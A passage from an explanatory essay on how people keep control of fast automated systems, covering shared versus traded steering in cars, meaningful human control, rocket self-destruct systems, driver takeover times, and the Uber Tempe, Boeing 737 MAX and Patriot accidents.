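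Drivers also went faster with continuous guidance, at 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7 km/h. At a braking rate of 8 m/s², this increases the braking distance from 54 m to 62 m. Removing the guidance at high speed solved most of this problem with almost no loss of accuracy. De Winter answers that a speed limiter would prevent speeding altogether without shared steering. But a car could have both devices, so this is a weak argument against shared control. The volunteers also drove each version for only one session, and people may adapt differently over months.

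Crash records from real roads are less encouraging. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found that partial automation in BMW and Nissan cars added no safety benefit beyond that of features such as automatic emergency braking. Partial automation combines lane centring with speed control under the driver's supervision, and Nissan's version lets the driver steer along with it. The finding suggests that better lane-keeping in a simulator doesn't guarantee fewer crashes.

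### When driver and car disagree

If a car with haptic shared control starts to overtake while the driver wants to stay in the lane, the two push the wheel in opposite directions. Software can try to predict what the driver wants, but de Winter points out that no prediction is perfect, so some conflicts will happen. Drivers who find these conflicts annoying may switch the system off and lose its benefits.

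Traded control has its own annoyances. Petermeijer and colleagues compared traded and shared control on a test track, with the same software steering the car uncomfortably close past a parked vehicle. Under traded control, correcting the path switched the automation off, so drivers had to steer alone. They preferred shared control, which let them move the car over while the automation kept running, though they had to push against it.

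The forces cause more trouble when a driver has to swerve. In *Highly Automated Driving* (van Dintel, 2019), a master's thesis from Delft, 30 people in a simulator took control of an automated car travelling at 100 km/h. In half of the drives they got full control at once, and in the other half the automation kept guiding the wheel. Drivers with guidance steered more steadily but passed closer to obstacles. They also fought the wheel more with a time budget of 5 s than with one of 7 s.

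The design of the guidance probably explains part of this. It planned every lane change to last 4 s, so when 5 s were available, the driver had 1 s to look up and respond. A driver who needed longer had to turn more sharply than the planned path, against the motor. Planning quicker lane changes in emergencies might avoid this conflict, but the guidance would then push harder when a wrong push does the most harm.

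George and colleagues studied how such conflicts feel to the driver. Their 24 volunteers wore virtual-reality headsets and overtook slower traffic on a rural road at 50 km/h, four times with shared control and four times with traded control. In every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the volunteer had to prevent the crash. The harder the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the volunteers felt the car understood them. They liked gentle guidance that matched what they were trying to do. The volunteers knew the car might fail, and it failed every time, so the experiment is better evidence about how the controls feel than about how drivers respond to a surprise.

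Car testers now reward designs that reduce these conflicts. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving* (2026), a rating protocol from the European body that tests new cars, includes a manoeuvre that imitates steering round a pothole at 72 km/h. A car earns most of the available points if its lane centring keeps helping throughout, and more if the driver needs little force to overrule it. In a full lane change, however, the assistance must stop pushing and resume in the new lane. The protocol thus favours shared control for small corrections and full driver control for lane changes.

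### Hands on the wheel, mind elsewhere

Abbink expects that a driver whose hands are busy will also pay attention. Petermeijer finds this plausible but sees little evidence for it, and warns of drivers who are "hands-on" and "mind-off". De Winter adds that the forces are sometimes too weak to feel, such as when the car is already on the right path, so a driver may not notice whether the system is on. Volvo's Pilot Assist needs status lights and warnings to keep drivers' hands on the wheel.

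IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* gives these doubts some support. Drivers who borrowed cars with Pilot Assist ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the system on than off, even though it required them to keep their hands on the wheel.

Some evidence also supports Abbink's view. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 owners of cars with partial automation. Ford's and Nissan's cooperative systems kept helping when the driver steered within the lane, while Tesla's and General Motors' stopped. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes how the owners watched a video of their kind of car passing a trailer that was touching the lane line. Ford and Nissan owners were 40% less likely than Tesla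 and General Motors owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, and 48% less likely when the trailer was weaving.

Most owners in both groups believed that their own system kept helping when they steered, so a difference in beliefs is an unlikely cause. Hands-free driving doesn't explain the difference by itself either, since each group contained one system that allowed it and one that didn't. IIHS suggests that drivers put off steering if it means repeatedly reactivating the system. But the owners were predicting their own behaviour, and they had chosen their cars, so people who like to steer may have picked cars that allow it.

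### Does the complexity of the road decide?

Petermeijer thinks Abbink and de Winter disagree partly because they picture different roads. On a simple, well-structured road such as a motorway, automation can detect a problem early and request a takeover in good time. Drivers then make few mistakes, and traded control works best. In moderately complex surroundings, nobody knows in advance how much time there will be to take over, so drivers need to share control, keeping their hands on the wheel and correcting errors as they happen. In the most complex surroundings, such as crowded city centres, a person may have to drive without automation.

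He calls this a hypothesis, and none of the experiments described here tests it directly. George and colleagues compared shared and traded control, but only on a single rural road. Van Dintel varied the time budget but not the surroundings, and found that guidance caused more conflict when time was short, which is when Petermeijer expects sharing to help. The comparison isn't exact, because van Dintel's drivers had been doing something else while the car drove itself. Reviewers can't easily fill the gap by combining other studies, because Hagenow and colleagues found no common set of tests. A direct test would run the same steering software with shared and traded control on roads of varying complexity, and include failures the drivers don't expect.

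The hypothesis also depends on how good the automation is. Petermeijer expects the range of traded control to grow as technology improves, and Waymo's taxis already drive through city streets without anyone at the wheel. A vehicle can also be designed to switch between forms of control during a trip. *Evaluating Shared Control in Real-World Conditions* describes a real car that moves between ordinary power steering, shared control and full automation when a driver-monitoring system triggers the change.

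Better automation doesn't steadily reduce the need for shared control, however. De Winter and colleagues cite the "lumberjack hypothesis", which holds that the better automation normally works, the worse people cope when it fails. Drivers stay alert if a system fails every few minutes, and they aren't needed if it never fails. Shared control may therefore be most useful for cars that drive well enough for people to stop paying attention but not well enough for their makers to take responsibility.

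## View four: people should decide before the event

On the fourth view, people control a fast machine by choosing where, when and for what purpose it may act, by testing it, and by taking responsibility for the result. An automatic brake has about two seconds to act, but the engineers who set its thresholds had years to think about them. On this view, those engineers and the regulators who approved their work control the car, although none of them is there when it brakes.

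Supporters point out that a person at the controls may control little. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) mentions someone who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. The machine waits for this person every time, but the person has neither the information nor the options to influence much. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation that made the same point in talks on autonomous weapons. The delegation argued that an operator who reflexively approves every strike a weapon recommends exercises "little, if any, judgment", whereas designers can build judgement into the automation.

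If every earlier decision counted as control, though, a company could claim control by having somebody sign a form. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore set two conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing. Other writers use the phrase differently. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), for example, uses it to mean that an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene, which is closer to the view that a person must always be able to step in.

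### Tracking and tracing

A system tracks human reasons if it responds to the ones that matter morally in the situation, and would have behaved differently if those reasons or the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the second condition with software that learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies. It classified new photos correctly, but only because most of the wolves in its training photos stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Engineers therefore need to know what a system would do in cases that have not come up yet, even if its record is good.

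Nobody has to be present for tracking to work. A thermostat that someone set in October still follows their wishes on a January night while they sleep. The reasons a system tracks can belong to designers or legislators instead of the user, and they can be bad. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon controls it, and is guilty because of that control.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash when it happens, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink and drive.

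The same person has to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for using it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how responsibility for a weapon can spread until nobody holds it. Programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that commanders will decide when to use it. Commanders accept that the decision is theirs but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. A law that names someone to pay for the damage does not solve this problem, since a company can be liable without employing anyone who understood the risk.

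Users may not even know that a system exists. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) cites the two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Faulty sensor readings set off a new automatic control system that the pilots did not know was on board.

### An automatic brake, step by step

An engineer can check tracking by changing one fact at a time and seeing whether the brake's response changes as people's reasons require.

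| Change in the situation | Reason that matters | What the brake should do |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps into the road | The pedestrian's safety | Brake hard |
| The pedestrian is pushing a bicycle, far from any crossing | The pedestrian's safety, just as before | Brake just as hard |
| The shape on the road is only a shadow | The safety of the driver behind | Do nothing |
| The driver is already pulling out to pass | The driver's own plan | Hold off while the driver can still steer clear |
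| The road is wet | Everyone's safety | Start braking earlier |

An Uber test car failed the second of these checks in Arizona in March 2018, when it killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. US accident investigators found that the software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and with each change it discarded the history it needed to predict her path. It detected the emergency 1.2 s before impact but delayed braking for one second, because Uber had programmed a delay to prevent unnecessary braking. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted automatic brake while its own software was driving.

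The delay responded to a real human reason, since people don't want a car that brakes for shadows, but it sacrificed a much more important one. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which is about software agents, describes how a system can track people's immediate reasons perfectly but fail to track the more distant reasons behind them.

The next condition is tracing. Uber's engineers had programmed the delay and relied on the test driver to brake, but the car sounded no alarm until 0.2 s before impact. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that naming the driver or an engineer as responsible afterwards would not satisfy this condition. The responsible person needs suitable training and a system that allows them to act.

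An ordinary automatic brake can meet the condition more easily. It does so if a chief engineer knows its thresholds, its test results and how often it brakes unnecessarily, and formally takes responsibility for all three, even if the driver has never read the manual. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also expect users to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and designers to make that check reasonably easy.

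Even a brake that responds to every reason needs someone to decide how much each reason counts. A more sensitive brake protects more pedestrians but causes more rear-end collisions. Kozlovski points out that reasons often fail to settle such choices, just as they may not settle whether someone should become a lawyer or a clarinettist. A person can still commit to one option, but a machine with 0.2 s to act needs a choice that somebody has already made. A committee can take months to make that choice and write down why. This is a good argument for deciding beforehand, though Kozlovski leaves open how people should choose.

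Kozlovski discusses a rule under which a car would follow its user's immediate wishes unless they conflict with a more distant reason, such as safety. Under this rule, a car that had given its user control would take it back if she failed to slow down for an obstruction. Many automatic brakes instead let the driver override them by pressing the accelerator.

### Operating limits

Setting operating limits is the most direct way to decide beforehand. Suppose that a car can see clearly for *d* metres, takes *t* seconds to start braking, and then slows at a rate *a*. It can stop within the distance it sees only if its speed is at most

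$$v_{\max} = a\left(\sqrt{t^2 + \frac{2d}{a}} - t\right)$$

With the 0.2 s delay from the opening example, this gives the following limits:

| Conditions | Clear view | Braking | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 60 m | 8 m/s² | 106 km/h |
| Wet road | 60 m | 4 m/s² | 76 km/h |
| Fog, dry road | 30 m | 8 m/s² | 73 km/h |
| Parked cars that could hide a child | 10 m | 8 m/s² | 40 km/h |

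The car in the opening example would have stopped about 1.6 m short of the obstacle if it had been travelling at 104 km/h (29 m/s) instead of 108 km/h. Whoever sets a speed limit like this can take as long as they need, and can ask how much of a slowdown people will accept.

A rule can work even if the people who write it don't foresee everything, although the usual objection to deciding in advance is that they can't. A speed limit, for example, works equally well for a fallen tree or a cow. The person setting it has to foresee only the shortest distance the car will be able to see and the worst grip its tyres will have. But the limit fails if something comes towards the car, or enters from the side closer than *d*, and the designers did not allow for that.

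As with takeover requests, the machine has to detect when it has reached a limit, and it needs something safe to do when that happens. A car can easily check its position, speed and the time of day, but it has more trouble measuring how slippery the road is.

Some designers rely on users to respect a system's limits. After fatal crashes in Florida in 2016 and 2019, US accident investigators criticised Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads with cross traffic, although it had not designed the system for such roads. A limit that appears only in a manual depends on the driver's attention, and deciding before the event was supposed to avoid relying on that attention.

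Designers can also change the surroundings instead of the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it has lanes to itself. Kozlovski discusses a proposal for "moral" limits, which could forbid a car to drive across lawns except in an emergency and stop it from judging its passenger's choice of destination.

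### Advance control directives

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023), a chapter that shares its main title with the 2026 paper, proposes a document in which a commander records what an autonomous system may do when nobody can intervene. Devitt calls it an advance control directive, after the advance care directives in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves.

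Devitt identifies three situations in which people lose track of machines, and proposes a different kind of rehearsal for each:

- **Fast systems**, such as automatic defences against missiles or cyberattacks, act before anyone can follow them. Commanders should watch them in slow motion in a simulator and work through each decision. At one-sixtieth of normal speed, a two-second engagement lasts two minutes.
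- **Slow systems**, such as an underwater vehicle on a long patrol, do so little that attention drifts. Here the simulator should speed things up. At 720 times normal speed, a month takes an hour.
- **Many systems in parallel**, such as a swarm of drones, do too much at once. Engineers should run the swarm through many simulated missions and show commanders how much the results vary.

The directive would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and the legal obligations. It would also divide responsibility for the machine's functions between the manufacturer and the commander, and specify what the machine must record for later review.

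People may still approve what they have not understood. Devitt borrows an answer from medicine, where a directive is invalid if the patient received misleading or insufficient information. Likewise, a commander who received only part of the facts could not be fully responsible for the result. This makes consent harder to fake, but it also lets a commander use ignorance as an excuse, unless the rules require some minimum training first.

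The medical comparison also counts against the proposal. Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that advance care directives have not improved the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly and no conversation can cover every possible change. She replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it will keep to what they authorised. This reply is more convincing for a robot searching a collapsed mine than for a weapon facing an enemy who is trying to confuse it. Devitt leaves open whether such systems behave predictably enough, and she reports no trial of the method.

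### Rockets that destroy themselves

Rocket launches show what happens when rules set in advance replace a human operator. Rockets launched from US ranges carry a destruct system to keep them from falling on populated areas. For decades, an officer on the ground watched the rocket's path and could trigger the system by radio. Because the command took time to arrive, the officer had only 2.5 s to interpret the data and decide, according to *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*, a Mobility Engineering article that features a maker of the automatic system that replaces the officer. A rocket travelling at 2 km/s covers 5 km in that time.

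Officers could also destroy a rocket needlessly. In May 2017 safety officials in New Zealand ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron after a misconfigured ground system stopped passing on the rocket's tracking data. The rocket was working normally.

In the automatic version, a computer on the rocket works out the rocket's position and speed from satellite signals and motion sensors. It calculates where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped, and compares that point with boundaries that engineers loaded before launch. If the point crosses a boundary, the computer triggers the destruct system. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SpaceX Launch Pioneered Autonomous Termination System* reports that a Falcon 9 made the first launch with such a system on 19 February 2017.

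The ranges benefited mainly by needing fewer staff and being able to launch more often. In Air Force Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*, General Stephen Purdy, who ran the Florida range, estimated that a launch needs about 16 range systems with an officer-operated system and about five with an automatic one. It is harder to establish whether the automatic system also makes fewer mistakes, because few rockets stray off course. The change also took time. Under an earlier plan reported by Defense Daily, the ranges would keep supporting officer-operated systems for existing test programmes until October 2030.

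People still make most of the important decisions, but they make them earlier. Regulators decide how much danger to the public is acceptable, and US rules allow an expected 1 casualty per 10,000 launches. Engineers draw the boundaries and decide how long the computer may go without good data before it must act. That last question caused trouble for the officials in New Zealand. Range staff keep ships and aircraft away, and a launch team decides whether to go ahead.

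This is close to an ideal case for deciding beforehand. The system has one clear purpose, keeping debris off people, and engineers can express it as a line on a map. The line works whatever goes wrong with the rocket, so nobody has to foresee the fault. Staff can also clear much of the danger area, whereas carmakers cannot clear city streets.

The people who set the rules can still make mistakes. When SpaceX's Starship went out of control in April 2023, its automatic system correctly applied the rule and fired the explosives, but the engineers had misjudged them, and the rocket took roughly 40 seconds to break up. SpaceX had to strengthen the system before the FAA would let Starship fly again.

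### Measuring meaningful human control

Most writing on tracking and tracing is philosophical, but researchers at Delft have begun to measure both. In the overtaking experiment by George and colleagues, volunteers rated statements such as "I felt responsible for the driving task" after each drive, and the researchers compared the ratings with recordings of the volunteers' steering. Drivers who took longer to react to the automation's mistake tended to feel more in control, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Asking drivers whether they feel in control is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they are. The volunteers were aged 23 to 36 and came from one university community, and George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary.

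Suryana's 2026 dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, includes this experiment. He concludes that recordings of behaviour can capture parts of tracking but that nobody can infer tracing from behaviour alone, because a record of steering doesn't show whether anyone understood the system. To build tracking into the car's software, he interviewed experts about everyday dilemmas, such as overtaking a cyclist, and added a layer that scores each possible path by how well it serves the reasons of the people involved.

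Both studies of tracing concentrate on drivers, but for an automatic brake the people who approved it matter most. Researchers could give them new traffic situations, ask them to predict what the brake will do in each, and then run the tests. Those who often guessed wrong would not have understood what they approved.

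## Can a person respond in the time available?

An engineer who relies on a person to step in assumes that the person can do so in the time available. The view that a person must always be able to step in applies only where that assumption holds. Researchers have tested the assumption most thoroughly on drivers. Accidents involving a test car, an airliner and an air-defence system show what can happen when designers get it wrong.

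### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation. The mean takeover time over 520 cases, each the average for a group of volunteers, was 2.72 s, about the same as for the driver in the opening example who reached the brake too late. The group averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s across experiments, and individual drivers vary more.

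Drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They also responded sooner if they were not holding a device or looking at another task, and if the request to take over came as a sound or vibration instead of only a visual message. Age had no consistent effect.

The review by Liang and colleagues in *Human Factors* gives the size of some of these effects. In one simulator experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 s to respond in light traffic and 3.52 s in heavy traffic. Talking on the phone added less than 0.2 s in either. Older drivers in the same experiment were about as fast. Heavy traffic probably slows drivers more than a phone call does because they have more to understand before acting. In another experiment, drivers watching a video took 2.42 s to respond to a visual request, and 1.95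 s when the car added a sound and a vibration.

People also take longer to respond when they have more time. In one experiment they averaged 2.10 s with a time budget of 5 s and 2.89 s with 7 s. In another they averaged 2.07 s with a budget of 3 s and 3.47 s with 11 s. So people can respond faster than 2.72 s, and Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation. But the fastest averages in these experiments were about 1.5 to 2 s, which would use most or all of a two-second budget.

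Drivers of real test vehicles appear to respond much faster than people in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 s from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose own averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 s. The review attributes the gap to the difference between real cars and simulators, but it may also reflect attention, since test drivers are paid to watch the road, while many simulator volunteers were reading or watching videos. The companies also reported their own figures and may not all have measured response time to the same endpoint. Because the 1.14 s average comes from professionals who expect trouble, it is a poor guide to how quickly a car owner would respond after an hour of quiet motorway.

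### Why designing for the average fails

Takeover times are right-skewed because a few drivers take far longer than the rest. Suppose a system's drivers have a mean takeover time of 2.72 s and a standard deviation of 1.3 s, which is about as wide relative to the mean as in many of the experiments that Liang and colleagues list. If the times follow a log-normal curve, a common model for skewed response times, the median is 2.45 s and one driver in twenty needs more than 5.2 s.

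As calculated earlier, a car at 30 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² must start 1.88 s before impact. A driver with takeover time *T* and time budget *B* is too late to stop if

$$T > B - \frac{v}{2a} = B - 1.88\ \text{s}$$

| Time budget | Braking must start within | Drivers too late to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 s (fits the average test driver) | 1.1 s | 96% |
| 4.6 s (fits the average driver in experiments) | 2.7 s | 41% |
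| 7.0 s | 5.1 s | 5% |
| 10.0 s | 8.1 s | 0.4% |

The table overstates the failures at short budgets because people respond faster when the situation is urgent. Lowering the mean to 2.07 s, the average in the experiment with a 3 s budget, reduces the share in the top row only to 87%. At 7 s, the budget that experimenters use most often, one driver in twenty still cannot stop in time.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the mean and the standard deviation rise together. Something that slows the average driver, such as a video or a handheld phone, tends to slow the slowest drivers by more. If the mean in this example doubled and the curve kept its shape, the slowest 5% of drivers would need more than 10.4 s, rather than more than 5.2 s. This is a reason to adapt the time budget to the driver instead of adding the same few seconds to every average.

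### When a quick response is a bad one

Drivers given 5 s to take over did so faster than drivers given 7 s, but they did not drive better. The experimenters recommended at least 7 s. Liang and colleagues explain that people who have little time overreact, for example by swerving or braking harder than they need to. In a 2015 experiment by Brian Mok and colleagues, drivers had 2, 5 or 8 s to take over. Few of those with 2 s got past the hazard safely, while most of those with 5 or 8 s did.

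Drivers also steer unsteadily long after they first turn the wheel. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to regain stable control of their position in the lane. Takeover time is usually measured up to the first 2-degree turn of the wheel, so a driver can count as having taken over while still driving badly.

Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover time from each time budget that researchers had recommended and found that an average of 6.00 s remained, compared with an average takeover time of 2.65 s. In one experiment that compared remainders of 3, 4, 5 and 6 s, drivers needed at least 4 s to keep collisions below the chosen threshold. Speeding up the first movement by half a second with a better alarm helps, but drivers need most of the time for what they do after that movement.

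Experimenters also disagree about what counts as a good takeover. Some score it by how far the car stayed from a collision, but drivers can score well by braking so abruptly that they alarm themselves and the people driving behind them.

### The Uber test car

Uber relied on an attentive operator to intervene if its test car failed to respond properly. On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, the operator had been in the driver's seat for about 19 minutes when the car approached Elaine Herzberg. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 s before impact, when it was about 110 m away and travelling at about 44 mph.

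In the Uber crash described earlier, the software repeatedly reclassified the pedestrian, and then a delay Uber had programmed postponed braking. The alarm sounded 0.2 s before impact, when the car was less than 4 m from the pedestrian. The operator had been looking down at a phone and looked up about a second before the crash. She took hold of the wheel just before impact and braked after it.

Nobody can respond to an alarm in 0.2 s, but the operator's job was to watch the road without waiting for an alarm, and the street was lit. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car's stopping time is consistent with this conclusion. At 44 mph the car could have stopped if hard braking began 1.2 s before impact, so a driver who needed 1.0 s to react had to recognise the danger about 2.2 s before impact. The sensors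 had first detected the pedestrian more than three seconds before that.

An operator who was watching had a few seconds to respond, while one who relied on the car's alert had almost no time. Uber had made watching harder in October 2017 by cutting the crew of each car from two people to one. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, use the crash as an example of a wider pattern in which a machine hands over control to an operator who often has too little time to react.

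### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a new control system, MCAS, that its pilots did not know about. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. When that sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that if MCAS acted by mistake, the pilots would quickly recognise and counter the problem. They could do so with a thumb switch, and then cut power to the stabiliser with two switches between the seats.

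According to investigators for the US House of Representatives, federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees in ten, leaving the pilot more than twice as much movement to reverse.

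Boeing's simulator tests also left out many of the cockpit effects of a failed sensor. On the real flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall that was not happening, and the instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes. US accident investigators criticised Boeing for not testing how pilots would respond to all these alerts at once.

On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea less than 12 minutes after take-off. It had developed the same fault on its previous flight, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew, who cut off power to the stabilizer trim motor and landed safely.

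The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 knew about MCAS by March 2019, because Boeing had told airlines about it after the first crash. They cut power to the stabiliser motor about 35 s after MCAS first acted. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed.

Both crews had minutes to respond, many times longer than a driver has, but they did not correctly understand what was wrong. The task looked easy when measured in seconds because the assessment was based on pilots recognising a familiar fault. To find out how long pilots needed, Boeing would have had to test ordinary crews with the failure, unannounced and with every alarm sounding.

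### The Patriot batteries

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator approves. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for step-by-step approval. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, as describing "automated operations" with a human override.

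During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units fired on 11 targets, of which nine were missiles and two were friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* (2024) counts three friendly-fire incidents among 12 engagements, but in the third a US jet fired on a Patriot battery.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 22 March. Its identification transponder had failed without its crew knowing, and the Patriot computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew decided to fire in self-defence, so this was not a failure to veto an automatic launch. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, says they had about one minute to decide. Hawley's US Army study, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), gives less than ten seconds. Neither explains its figure,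 and the two may count from different moments.

The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The British inquiry into the shootdown, which killed both airmen, found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

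According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), commanders then tried to create time for a second look. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, carrying out the order launched a missile, which hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

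Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, so the officer could still have stopped it. But to do so, the officer would have had to realise within seconds that the machine had fired, that nobody had meant it to, and that the target was false.

It was also hard for crews to know when to doubt the machine. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights. Patriot batteries shot down two of those aircraft, or one in 20,500, so a crew watching friendly traffic would almost never have seen the system make a fatal mistake. But nearly one in five of the 11 targets it fired on was friendly, so operators most needed to be suspicious when its warnings were strongest.

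The Board recommended giving operators more control. Immediately after the second shootdown, the Air Force went further than that and withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its approval. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can get permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the restriction would have done.

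### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over the failure. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The warning that an overseer may become a "liability sponge" under the EU's AI Act describes the same danger.

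The Patriot case partly fits her argument. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had not stopped the missile that hit the F/A-18. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and the board was judging with hindsight. But the crews were not always blamed. US investigators found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had followed procedures and rules of engagement (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The F/A-18 pilot's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the operators responsible (Ricks, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, 2004).

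After the 737 MAX crashes, blame moved from the crews to Boeing. Boeing's chief executive said in April 2019 that in some cases the crews had not completely followed procedures. In January 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in a settlement. Few accidents get the kind of long public investigation that can evidently shift blame back to the designers.

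Tempe is the hardest case for Elish's argument, because the operator was looking at a phone and an attentive person could probably have done better. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. The criminal process was less even-handed. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. One can think she was at fault and still think Uber got off lightly, since it gave one person a job that people are known to do badly.

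Once the main provisions of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 take effect, the person in the driver's seat will not be liable for how an authorised car drives itself, including during a set period after a takeover request. Basing that period on the average takeover time would expose slower drivers to prosecution.

### Training and monitoring

Supporters of human intervention reply that these accidents involved badly prepared people. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot control officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and their skills in tracking aircraft had faded. Training also helps drivers. Zhang and colleagues found that people took over faster if they had done it before.

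The evidence from Patriot is discouraging but incomplete. After 2003 the Army began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. In a 2006 test of upgraded software, the batteries still shot at simulated friendly aircraft, and Hawley and his team saw many of the same human errors. The crews had prepared poorly for that test, so it doesn't show that good training would fail. By 2017 Hawley reported that such errors still occurred when tests departed from the script. He blamed short courses and a personnel system that moved operators on before they became expert.

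*Machine Failing* argues that even experienced Patriot crews could not have reduced the risk much, because the faulty identification system left them little time and poor information. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for radar-seeking missiles, but the Army had neither fixed the problem nor covered it in training. In *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) share Bainbridge's concern that nobody can rehearse an unforeseen fault.

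Before the 737 MAX returned to service in the United States, the FAA required pilots to practise in a simulator. It also required Boeing to change MCAS so that it compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column. With these changes, the aircraft depends much less on pilots responding quickly.

The other main remedy is driver monitoring, in which a camera tracks the eyes and can warn a driver who has looked away too long. According to Liang and colleagues, where drivers look strongly predicts slow responses, though poor light or an obstructed view can stop the cameras from working. In Tempe, a working system could have given the operator several more seconds to react. Uber had a camera pointed at her, but its supervisors seldom reviewed the recordings. After the crash, Uber put a second person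 back in each car and began monitoring operators live.

Warnings alone may not be enough. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to give drivers using Autopilot more reminders to pay attention. Four months later the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the remedy worked, partly because cars with the update were still crashing. Monitoring helps only when the danger is visible before the alarm sounds, as Herzberg was. When a child runs out from behind a parked van, an attentive driver gets hardly any more warning than a distracted one.

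### What would settle the question

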